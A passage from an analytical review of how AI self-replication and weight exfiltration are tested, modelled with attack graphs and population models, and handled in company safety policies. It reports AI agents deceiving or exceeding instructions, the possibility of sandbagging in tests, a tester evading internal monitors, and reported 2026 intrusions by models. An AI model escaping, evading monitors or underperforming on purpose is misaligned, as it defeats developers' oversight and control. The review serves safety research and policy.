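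The label was questionable from the start, because the scores near 0% in the matrix's entry come from tests that agents failed. A reader who saw only the label could not tell whether agents had failed or had never been tested.

The label was also based on RepliBench evidence that was about a year old. Claude Opus 4.6, which was out by the time the practitioner posted the matrix, succeeded in the break-in tests more than ten times as often as Claude Opus 4, from May 2025. Those tests involved single copies, not chains, but the older scores were clearly a poor guide to the models of early 2026.

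The matrix also listed adaptation to unfamiliar hardware as "Proposed", meaning there was no evidence for it. That label became outdated seven months later, in October, when Zhou and Freeman's hardware tests provided some evidence.

Some of the matrix's labels may still be accurate even though they look out of date. According to the matrix, agents have had almost no success setting up their own system for directing many compromised machines. The worm's copies did coordinate by sharing what they found and dividing up targets, but they used a system the researchers had built into the harness. The experiment therefore shows that agents can use such a system, but it did not test whether they could create one.

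An agent's failure in an evaluation applies only to the model and harness tested, and a new release can overturn it. A success by an open-weight model stays relevant for longer because anyone who has downloaded the model can keep using it. Defenders can still make that result less relevant, for instance by fixing the flaws that the agents exploited.

### Would a full table be enough?

An attack requires one agent to complete all the stages in sequence, under conditions that its earlier actions have partly created. Testing every stage separately would show only that some agent could attempt some version of each.

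The best results for different stages come from different models. Opus 4.6 was much better than the small open-weight models at breaking in and installing a model, but it cannot run on a television box. The 26-billion-parameter model that did run on such boxes was very slow. No single system has both Opus 4.6's skill and the small model's modest hardware needs, so it would be a mistake to combine the two results into one attack path.

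Stages can also interfere with each other. An agent might be able to transfer a very large set of files and, separately, keep a copy running unnoticed, but fail to do both because the transfer attracts attention. In a smaller example, the researchers measured the worm's copying and its installation of a model on a captured GPU in separate experiments, so the results don't show whether the two steps interfere.

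Testing every combination of methods would be impractical. If an agent had three methods available at each of the eight stages, a tester could try each method individually in 24 tests, but the methods would form 3⁸, or 6,561, sequences. Many of those sequences would be impossible or nearly identical, so the number of useful tests is smaller, though probably still far more than 24.

Guru and colleagues studied accounts that had misused Claude and found that coverage is also a poor measure of danger in known attacks. A table of stages would not show how well an agent links the steps together, even if every cell were marked "tested".

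### Why some gaps stay open in public

The least-tested steps are also the hardest to test safely. To measure how well an agent finds vulnerable machines on the real internet, researchers would have to let it attack computers without their owners' consent, which is illegal in most countries. Testing how long a copy survives against defenders would require building one that is good at surviving, and if it escaped containment, it could do the damage the test was meant to help prevent.

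Guan and colleagues published their results but withheld much of the worm's design, including parts of its reasoning system and most of its tools. They consulted their university and informed several Canadian government bodies before releasing the paper. Vetted researchers may eventually be able to request the code under a usage agreement, and the team plans to release the test network openly so others can evaluate defences on it.

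Air and colleagues, by contrast, published their prompts, set-up scripts and run records. The difference may be reasonable. An attacker would gain little from their release, because their agents used harnesses that were already public and attacked deliberately easy targets. The worm's specially built harness, which accounted for much of its success, would be more useful to a criminal.

For guarded weights, the main obstacle to testing is secrecy. Only the developer of a closed model can test an agent against the real defences around its weights, and publishing a weakness would help human thieves as well as warn the public. A developer may have run such tests without disclosing them, so "Not tested" in the table means only that the published studies describe no test.

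Restricted testing could cover some of these stages. A small group would run the experiment and share the details only with people it has vetted. Guan and colleagues argue that society needs evidence about such threats before criminals demonstrate them, and that qualified researchers should be able to reproduce the results. They also want other experts to review the containment plan separately from the scientific findings, and they call for minimum standards for isolation, monitoring and emergency shutdown.

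The drawback of private testing is that everyone else has to trust the testers. A developer has an interest in reporting a reassuring result, and readers cannot check whether the agent had a good harness or enough time. Vetting also reduces the risk of a leak but does not remove it.

The case for restricted testing seems strongest for guarded weights, because the developer already controls both the model and the defences and can act on the results without sharing them. The case is weaker for agents that hide from defenders, because experimenters would have to create a dangerous tool that may not exist yet.

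## Can an attack graph represent an AI attacker that adapts?

An attack graph could in principle connect the steps that the replication evaluations test separately. But an analyst must list the possible kinds of step in advance, and an AI agent may try something that isn't on the list. Since 2025, researchers have adapted attack graphs and related models to attacks that involve AI, though apparently not yet to an AI system that copies itself.

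### Attack graphs for groups of AI agents

*ATAG* extends MulVAL, the attack-graph tool built by Ou and colleagues, to applications in which several AI agents pass work to one another. Instead of an inventory of machines, the analyst supplies:

- the agents, with the links between them and the ones that take input from users
- the tools and outside services each agent can use
- the language model behind each agent, the attacks known to work on that model, and any missing safeguards.

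No standard database of such attacks existed, so the researchers started one. Its 44 records covered 37 versions of language models and were based on three papers and on attacks the researchers carried out themselves.

One of their two test applications plans trips. One agent reads the user's request, a second researches the destination online, and a third writes the itinerary. Three rules describe the attack, in simplified form:

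1. An attacker can slip instructions to an agent that takes user input if its model is susceptible and nothing filters the input.
2. If that agent passes its work to one with internet access, and the second agent's model is also susceptible, the attacker can make the second agent read a malicious website.
3. If the second agent passes its work to the one that writes the final output, the attacker can plant false information there, again provided the model is susceptible.

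The tool derives from these rules that an outsider could send a traveller to a dangerous place. In the other application, which answers emails, a longer chain ends with an agent sending details of private messages to the attacker.

The tool reproduced every attack that the researchers had demonstrated, but they had written the rules to describe those same attacks. The result shows that MulVAL's rules can express attacks on AI agents, but it doesn't show that the tool would find an attack its developers had not thought of.

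In both applications, the attacker is an outsider who manipulates the agents. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, also maps attacks as a graph. Its five classes of attacker include outsiders, people who plant malicious content, and human insiders, but not the agent itself.

### Graphs made from an AI attacker's logs

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) start from a record of what an AI attacker did. Most of them work at Alias Robotics, the company behind the attacking agent. In their method, G-CTR, a language model reads the log of a penetration test and identifies the important machines, services and flaws, and the links between them. A program then removes dead ends and connects the rest to a single starting point.

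For each of five exercises, the language models produced a graph in less than a minute, while human experts took 30 to 90 minutes. The models found 70 to 90% of the key nodes in the experts' graphs. One model missed the central flaw in one exercise, and another labelled parts of a final report as flaws.

A graph made in this way can include a route that no analyst anticipated, as long as the agent tried it. But it leaves out routes the agent didn't try, so a defender can't use it to show that a network is safe.

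The researchers also used the graphs to guide the attacking agent during a test. At intervals, the system calculated which routes looked most promising and added a summary to the agent's instructions. They compared three versions on a single target with a well-known flaw from 2014:

| Guidance | Successful runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 15 | 13% |
| Summary from a fixed template | 3 of 15 | 20% |
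| Summary written by a language model | 6 of 14 | 43% |

The rise from 20% to 42.9% reported in the paper's abstract compares the two kinds of summary. The improvement over no guidance is larger, from 13.3% (2 of 15) to 42.9% (6 of 14), but the samples are small. If guidance made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur about 11% of the time.

### Probabilities for the steps of an attack

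Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate how much damage people could do with help from AI. The lead researchers work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. They modelled nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by a state. In simplified form, each model calculates

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

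They considered using attack trees for the chance of success but decided against it. One network could not represent all the different networks that attackers target, there was little data on specific set-ups, and experts would have had to supply too many estimates. Instead, they selected the ATT&CK tactics that each scenario requires and assumed that an attack succeeds only if every one of them does:

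P(success) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B),

where sᵢ is success at the i-th tactic and B is the AI system's score on a benchmark of hacking skill. Each probability depends on success at the previous step and on how capable the AI system is.

Nine security experts estimated the values for one scenario, ransomware against a small company. For the others, the researchers used language models to simulate experts. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected damage. Both groups estimated the ransomware scenario, and the human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated ones, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

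### No published graph of self-replication

Nobody appears to have published an attack graph in which a model tries to exfiltrate its own weights or set up working copies of itself. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) lists self-exfiltration as a way of losing control of an AI system, but it uses hazard analysis, a method from safety engineering.

The closest published graph may be the one in Matsuoka (2026), *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. It describes how a hidden instruction could cause many agents to destroy data at around the same time. The instruction might be in a model's weights, an agent's memory or an add-on, and would do nothing until triggered. An attacker could plant it before or after the software's release, or have agents pass it on to one another. Replication is therefore only one route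 to destruction in this graph, and the agents copy an instruction rather than a model. Matsuoka found no public record of an attack that followed the whole graph.

A graph that ends at a goal also can't show whether copies would keep multiplying, so Matsuoka calculates this separately. Suppose there are two kinds of agent, and each infected agent passes the instruction to an average of 0.5 agents of its own kind and 0.6 of the other. Neither kind could sustain the spread alone, but together they produce 1.1 new infections for each existing one, so the number of infections grows. In Matsuoka's example, which also uses invented rates, the growth factor is 1.092. Isolating agents from one another and limiting what they store reduce it to 0.381.

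Such a graph may be possible, although none has been published. Several features of AI agents would make it hard to build, and some of these problems have better solutions than others.

### Flaws that are not on any list

MulVAL derives attacks from known flaws. An AI agent can read about a flaw that became public after the analyst built the graph, as Guan and colleagues' worm did, or find a new one itself. According to SoftwareSeni's *AI model risk and rogue agents*, a company blog post, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw to reach Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. A scanner for known flaws would not have found this one.

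Defenders faced this problem long before AI agents, because human attackers also use unknown flaws, or "zero-days". *k-Zero Day Safety* (Wang, Jajodia and colleagues, 2013) assumes that any program an attacker can contact over the network might have one, rather than guessing which unknown flaws exist. It defines k as the smallest number of different unknown flaws an attacker would need to reach a given asset.

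In their example, an outsider wants to control an internal machine. A firewall blocks direct connections to it but allows connections to a web server, which can connect to the internal machine. Both machines run the same remote-login program. If there are no known flaws, an ordinary attack graph contains no attack. But a single unknown flaw in the login program would let the outsider take over the web server and then the internal machine, so k = 1. If the administrator lets only certain addresses use the login program on the web server, every route requires at least two different flaws, so k = 2.

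The effect of a change is not always obvious. In one of the paper's case studies, a company adds a backup server to protect important data, and k rises from 2 to 3, stays at 2 or falls to 1, depending on where the server is placed in the network.

Calculating k exactly is NP-hard, though a program can check fairly quickly whether k is above a small fixed number. *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers (Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues), also points out that the original method requires a complete attack graph.

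A larger k, meaning that an attacker needs more unknown flaws, is safer because an attacker is unlikely to have several available at once. This is less true of an AI agent that is good at finding flaws. If the chance of having any particular flaw is 1%, and the chances are independent, raising k from 1 to 2 reduces the attacker's chance of success from 1% to 0.01%. If the agent can find each flaw half the time, the same change only reduces it from 50% to 25%. The same k therefore gives less protection against a more capable attacker, though the metric can still help to compare two versions of a network.

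It also gives little information about insiders. Wang and colleagues treat an insider's access as a starting assumption, and they note that if every machine might have an insider, no network is safe, even one without flaws. For a research agent with permission to work directly on its own weights, k could be 0, because the agent can read the files without exploiting a flaw.

### Defenders who respond

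The usual assumption that an intruder never loses access leaves out defenders who respond. *CyGym* (2025), a network attack simulator, includes part of that response by adding a previously unknown attack to the defender's list of known attacks once the defender has discovered and analysed it.

G-CTR uses a game called Cut-the-Rope. An attacker moves along a path towards a target, while a defender inspects one place at a time without knowing where the attacker is. Solving the game gives the best strategy for each side. In one small example, the defender's best strategy is to make 67% of inspections at a point the attacker passes through during lateral movement and 33% at a database. The attacker then has at most a 3.5% chance of reaching the target undetected.

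That figure depends on how fast the attacker moves. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues assumed an average of two steps between inspections, but an AI agent might take many more if the defender relies on human staff. The game also has only one attacker in one place. If several copies of an agent are running, catching one doesn't end the attack.

For self-exfiltration, the assumption that access is permanent is probably more accurate at the end of the path than at the beginning. While the agent is still inside the company, the developer can close its account, but the developer may have no way to remove a copy running elsewhere. An analyst could therefore reasonably treat a successful escape as permanent, even in a model where defenders can reverse the earlier steps.

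### Permissions and persuasion

An agent may not need to exploit software, because it might use a permission its operator gave it or persuade an employee to do something for it.

Attack graphs can represent steps that use legitimate permissions or users' mistakes, as well as steps that exploit flaws. Many edges in Dacier and Deswarte's privilege graph were ordinary permissions. Wang and colleagues represent users' mistakes as starting conditions, and in *ATAG*'s email example the attacker relies on an agent's legitimate permission to search the inbox. Most descriptions of attack graphs refer to flaws because that is the data analysts usually have, but the mathematics doesn't require it.

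Collecting the data is the harder problem. An analyst can easily add a step called "persuade an administrator", but would have little basis for estimating its probability. A scanner can list the software on a network, but not which employees would believe a convincing message or what favours they might grant. Murray and colleagues had no suitable benchmark for persuasion, so they estimated its success from scores on hacking tasks, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

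An attack graph records which permissions an agent has gained, but not whether the agent's operator would object to how it uses them.

### Step rates that depend on the test

The probabilities in a graph are useful only if an analyst can combine them correctly. *ATAG* takes published success rates for attacks on each language model and multiplies them along a path, which assumes that the attacks succeed independently. All three agents in its trip planner run on GPT-4o-mini, so their weaknesses are probably related. If each of three attacks succeeds 60% of the time, the whole path succeeds about 22% of the time when the results are independent, but 60% of the time when one success guarantees the others.

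When several routes lead to the same goal, *ATAG* uses only the riskiest one. For the accounting firm's payroll data, it would give a probability of 0.20, which is the chance of success through the payroll server. But an intruder who tries both servers succeeds with probability 0.29.

The SaferAI models handle dependence between steps better, because experts estimate each step on the assumption that the previous one succeeded. But conditioning on the previous step alone is enough only if an attacker can't complete that step without completing all the earlier ones. The second target used by Air and colleagues doesn't meet this condition, because agents could gain administrator rights there without logging in.

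The rates also vary with the harness. Tests of G-CTR suggest this, and tests of Incalmo showed it more clearly. An analyst who applies a measured rate to a different combination of model, harness and target is guessing.

Matsuoka deals with this by not transferring success rates between experiments. A laboratory result can show that a step is possible, but a path of such steps remains hypothetical until someone observes the whole path. This rule seems right for replication, because the evidence comes from many different models and networks. However, following it means there is no overall probability, which is often what decision-makers want most.

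A model might also perform badly in a test on purpose. Suppose it completes each of four independent steps half the time in the test, but could complete each one 80% of the time. The test would imply a 6% chance of finishing the path, when the true chance is 41%. The graph can't reveal that the measurements are too low, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on them.

Murray and colleagues do something similar, but to allow for future progress. They calculate the damage for the AI systems of late 2025 and again for a hypothetical system that solves every task in their benchmarks. If a defence looks adequate in both cases, it matters less whether an AI system underperformed in tests. The second case may still not be an upper limit, because a system that solves every task could be more capable than the benchmarks can measure.

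### An attacker that may never try

An attack graph describes what an attacker could achieve by trying, but leaves out whether it would try. This simplification is sensible for a bank, which can be fairly sure that someone wants its money. Whether an AI system would try to copy itself is much less certain, and Air and colleagues suggest that current systems may lack a lasting motivation to do so.

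The SaferAI models at least keep this question separate, because they have different terms for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the chance of success. A similar calculation is possible for AI agents. To use invented figures, if a company runs ten million agent sessions a year, one session in a million includes an escape attempt, and 1% of attempts succeed, the expected number of escapes is 0.1 a year. If agents never tried to escape, the expected number would be zero, however easy escape was. An attack graph can help estimate only the success rate, not the number of sessions or how often agents try.

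Treating the chance of an attempt and its chance of success as independent could also be misleading. A capable agent might try only when it sees an easy route, so attempts would be rare but usually successful. Agents running on the same model might also respond to the same situation in the same way, so there could be hundreds of attempts in one day after a year with none.

Researchers would also have to agree on what counts as an attempt. In *What do the latest “rogue AI” security incidents mean for businesses?*, Goncalves De Oliviera argues for scepticism about whether the models in the 2026 incidents had gone rogue. One analyst might count OpenAI's July incident as evidence of a tendency to escape, but another might see only agents pursuing a test score too aggressively. The definition they choose could change the estimated rate of attempts from zero to something substantial.

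### Assumptions, bottlenecks and measured rates

These problems are serious for anyone who wants a single probability of escape. They matter less for other uses of a graph.

To build an attack graph, an analyst has to state what access the agent starts with, which steps it can take and what each step requires. Someone who disagrees can then point to a specific assumption. Murray and colleagues give this as a reason for publishing numbers they don't yet trust. In their study, the experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about the chance of success at each step. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1, but the difference suggests that more research on hacking skill alone would leave much of the disagreement unresolved.

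A graph can also reveal bottlenecks that several routes share, even without probabilities. Matsuoka shows that scanning a model before release would stop a hidden instruction planted in its weights but not one planted later in an agent's memory. An independent check on what agents may do and backups that agents can't alter both work however the instruction arrived. If either control holds, the attacker's success rate at other steps doesn't matter. The conclusion could still be wrong if the analyst has left out a route that avoids the bottleneck.

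Finally, analysts can update the measured rates in a graph without rebuilding the rest of it. For example, when later Claude models got better at copying weights in the tests by Air and colleagues, changing that one rate would have shown that another step now limited the result. There is no published rate for a closed model trying to get its own guarded weights out, so an analyst would have to try a range of values and report how much the result changes.

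## How else is the replication threat modelled, and what decisions rest on it?

An attack path that ends with a working copy of an AI model on an outside machine does not show whether the copy could pay for its hardware, whether it would multiply faster than people could shut it down, or how its developer would respond. Other threat models start from these questions, and AI companies' published safety policies resemble those models more than attack graphs.

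### A population instead of a path

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, grew out of the team that published the 2023 replication tasks. METR introduced the "rogue replication" threat model in 2024, according to Air and colleagues. Its November 2025 assessment of an OpenAI model defines rogue replication as AI systems' ability to acquire and maintain the resources they need to operate independently of humans, and to evade attempts to shut them down. Like the 2023 list of abilities, this definition leaves out how the agents first got loose.

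The threat comes from a population of agents, so the population's growth rate matters more than whether one attempt succeeds. As an invented example, suppose 100 copies are running. In an average month they obtain enough computing power to add 20% to their number, while people shut down 10%. The population grows 10% a month and reaches about 314 after a year. If people shut down 30% a month instead, the population shrinks 10% a month and only about 28 copies remain after a year.

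If replication is modelled as population growth, a defence doesn't have to block every path, as a cut in an attack graph does. The population can shrink even while some copies still replicate, so several partial measures, such as stricter checks on people who rent GPUs, might be enough together. Unlike an attack graph, though, a growth rate doesn't show which steps the growth depends on.

The rates may also change over time. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), copies that are better at avoiding detection or making money would gradually replace the others. That requires copies to differ in ways they pass on when they replicate. If they all had the same weights, harness and instructions, selection would have little effect. But the worm built by Guan and colleagues sometimes changed its own code, so some variation is plausible.

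The main obstacle to a rogue AI population's growth would probably be people trying to stop it. METR expected that such a population would have to run complex operations very reliably while law enforcement and fraud-prevention teams were looking for it. The published replication tests include no such opponents, so there is little evidence about how quickly these teams would shut copies down.

### Means, motive and opportunity

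METR's first Frontier Risk Report, from May 2026, covers an earlier stage, when the agents are still inside the company that built them. METR studied whether the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Such agents could stay on the company's own computers and use its copy of the weights, so an attack graph with self-exfiltration as its only goal would miss them.

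According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a priority.

In a video about the report, Wiblin (2026) divides the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. On means, METR found that agents could complete software projects that take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. The agents were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

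The evidence on motive comes from ordinary work, where agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish, or to appear to have finished. Wiblin points out that extra computing power would often help them finish, which gives them a reason to take it. OpenAI's July 2026 incident, in which the agents were looking for test answers, fits this account. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

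To test opportunity, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misaligned model. He got past the existing monitors with modest effort. They would have caught him almost immediately if they had also covered his notes, which matters because models at the time had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks. He estimated that a rogue Claude would be caught within days, or at most weeks. According to Wiblin, Anthropic and OpenAI also required two people to approve any access to model weights, so an agent had less opportunity to copy itself than to start a small deployment.

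Wiblin says that the models "have" the means, motive and opportunity, whereas METR says only that they "plausibly" do. METR also expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so its findings about the models of early 2026 are weak evidence about those in use at the end of the year.

This approach covers whether the agent has a reason to act and what the company would do once it noticed, both of which attack graphs usually omit. But a verdict on a whole company does not show which permission to remove first. The company would need something closer to a graph of its own systems to decide that.

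### Security levels for model weights

A company can also begin with the attacker it wants to keep out. In 2024, Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, proposed five security levels for model weights. In simplified form, they are:

| Level | The defences can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised criminals and insiders |
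| SL4 | Routine operations by states with leading hacking abilities |
| SL5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) uses this scale to recommend that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for AI systems that could significantly help expert teams make new kinds of chemical or biological weapons.

A security level describes the attacker's strength, whereas an attack path describes the route. Two companies at the same level could have different weaknesses. To justify a claim that it has reached SL4, a company would still have to look for routes through its defences, and attack graphs and adversary emulation could help. A level is useful because a company can set it as a goal before anyone has listed the routes.

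A rogue agent is hard to place on the scale because it is an insider, which suggests SL3, but might be as skilled as the attackers at SL4. The levels also cover only the theft of weights, so they don't protect against agents that run on public weights or misuse a model without copying it.

### Arguing that a model is not capable enough

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The simplest kind, an inability argument, is that the system could not do the harm even if it tried.

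METR's November 2025 assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a worked example. METR first estimated the model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes to do a software task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

METR then extended the past trend by six months, using a deliberately fast rate of progress, and got an upper bound of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. At that level, a model would probably still fail more than half the time at tasks that take an expert over 20 hours. One of METR's examples is setting up inference software that keeps working when hardware fails, which a lasting population of replicas would need. METR also expected agents to do worse in messy real situations than in tests, and concluded that OpenAI's models were unlikely to be capable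 of rogue replication in the next six months.

The argument depended on the trend having no sudden break, and on assurances from OpenAI that METR had not verified, for example that nobody had artificially suppressed the model's abilities. Under the terms of its access, METR needed OpenAI's approval for the published text.

By the following spring, the part about task length was much weaker. Wiblin reports that the best models METR examined could complete almost all of its software tasks, including ones that take a person 10 or 20 hours. METR still thought a large rogue deployment would fail, but now because agents were bad at stealth and judgement. This may well have been true, but stealth is harder to measure than task length, so it is also harder to tell when the argument will no longer hold.

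Anthropic had a similar difficulty with a different threshold, the ability to do the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic (2026) judged in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than the company would like. It therefore also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

An inability argument can cover routes that nobody has listed. If an agent is unreliable at every long task, it will be unreliable on an unexpected path too. But an argument that relies on one specific weakness, such as being unable to open an account with a cloud provider, works only if every path requires that step. An attack graph is a good way to check whether every path does.

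### How Anthropic's threshold disappeared

Anthropic's policy groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 is the baseline, and ASL-3 adds stronger protection against misuse and theft. The place of replication in the policy has changed several times:

| Version | In force from | Place of autonomous replication |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | A trigger for ASL-3 safeguards |
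| 2.0 | October 2024 | Part of a checkpoint that leads to more testing |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | An example of an ability the checkpoint may point towards |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No threshold or checkpoint |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | No threshold or checkpoint |

The original trigger was that a model "shows early signs of autonomous self-replication ability", as quoted in a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. The trigger mattered at the time because Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes.

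In 2024, Anthropic said it had chosen the trigger to have some threshold while it learned more about the threats. It had since concluded that replication "at the levels we initially considered" did not require ASL-3. It replaced the trigger with a checkpoint, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines as the ability to perform a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. If a model reached this checkpoint, Anthropic would test for more advanced abilities and aim to have ASL-3 security in place or nearly in place.

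This explanation is reasonable, but only for the early levels of the ability. An agent that can install a copy of itself on an undefended server is not dangerous merely because it can do so, and outsiders can already do much the same with open-weight models. However, Anthropic did not replace the old trigger with a higher one.

*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* criticised the 2024 version for a different omission. The new policy did not address self-exfiltration, or models that scheme against their developer, apart from mentioning replication in parentheses. The old policy's goal of "containment" had included stopping a model from escaping, but the new one aimed only to stop others from stealing it. The critic conceded that the old policy had not really required containment at ASL-3 either.

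Anthropic made this gap more noticeable in May 2025 when it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security has to stop, partly because only a small number of employees might be able to steal a model. That argument is sensible for people but less convincing for AI agents, because a company may run many copies of one model and, as Wiblin describes, agents often inherit the permissions of the employee who uses them.

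Replication stopped being a threshold in 2024, and version 3.0 removed the replication checkpoint in 2026, although Air and colleagues write that version 3.0 dropped replication from the ASL-3 thresholds. Anthropic's list of changes describes version 3.0 as a complete rewrite and gives no separate reason for this removal. The general reasons for the rewrite were that fixed lists of safeguards had proved too rigid and that one company could not keep the overall risk low if its competitors did not take similar measures. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic expected some people to be upset about the move away from hard commitments.

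The nearest remaining threshold covers AI systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and could carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much more likely. It was called "High-stakes sabotage opportunities" in version 3.0 and is called "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Self-exfiltration could fall under it, but one of the threshold's assumptions fits exfiltration badly. Anthropic suggests that developers show their models cannot carry out irreversible sabotage, and adds that irreversible would generally mean unnoticed. A company can often undo sabotage once it notices it, but if Jan Leike is right that exfiltration is almost impossible to reverse, the company probably could not recover the weights even after noticing they were gone.

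The new policy responds to part of the 2024 criticism. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, explicitly including AI systems. These searches could detect an escape attempt even without a replication threshold. But with a threshold, outsiders would also have known in advance which test result should lead to which safeguard.

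### OpenAI and the European Union

OpenAI made a similar change in 2025. It had tracked replication as part of "model autonomy", but the second version of its Preparedness Framework made it a research category. As Air and colleagues point out, this means replication no longer determines whether OpenAI can release a model. OpenAI reserves its tracked categories for risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy, and it judged that the research categories did not yet qualify. Replication seems to meet at least two of these criteria, since researchers have measured it and an escaped copy may be impossible to recall. Whether it is plausible and severe enough has become less debatable since the break-in tests of 2026.

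The February 2026 version of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, from a Shanghai laboratory, still gives self-replication its own category. It lists concerns ranging from agents that ignore resource limits to agents that hide their copies and spread without authorisation.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models. The chapter lists loss of control among the four risks that developers must always assess, and names self-replication as one possible source of it. It covers self-exfiltration separately, under security, as a form of insider threat, which is the same comparison made by writers who describe AI agents as insiders. Developers must protect against this threat whether or not anyone has shown that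 a model is capable of it.

The Code also gives developers five days to report a serious security breach, including one in which a model exfiltrates its own weights. The five days begin when the developer learns that its model was involved. Anthropic took about three months to find one of the 2026 intrusions by its models, and an escaped model could have made many copies of itself in that time.
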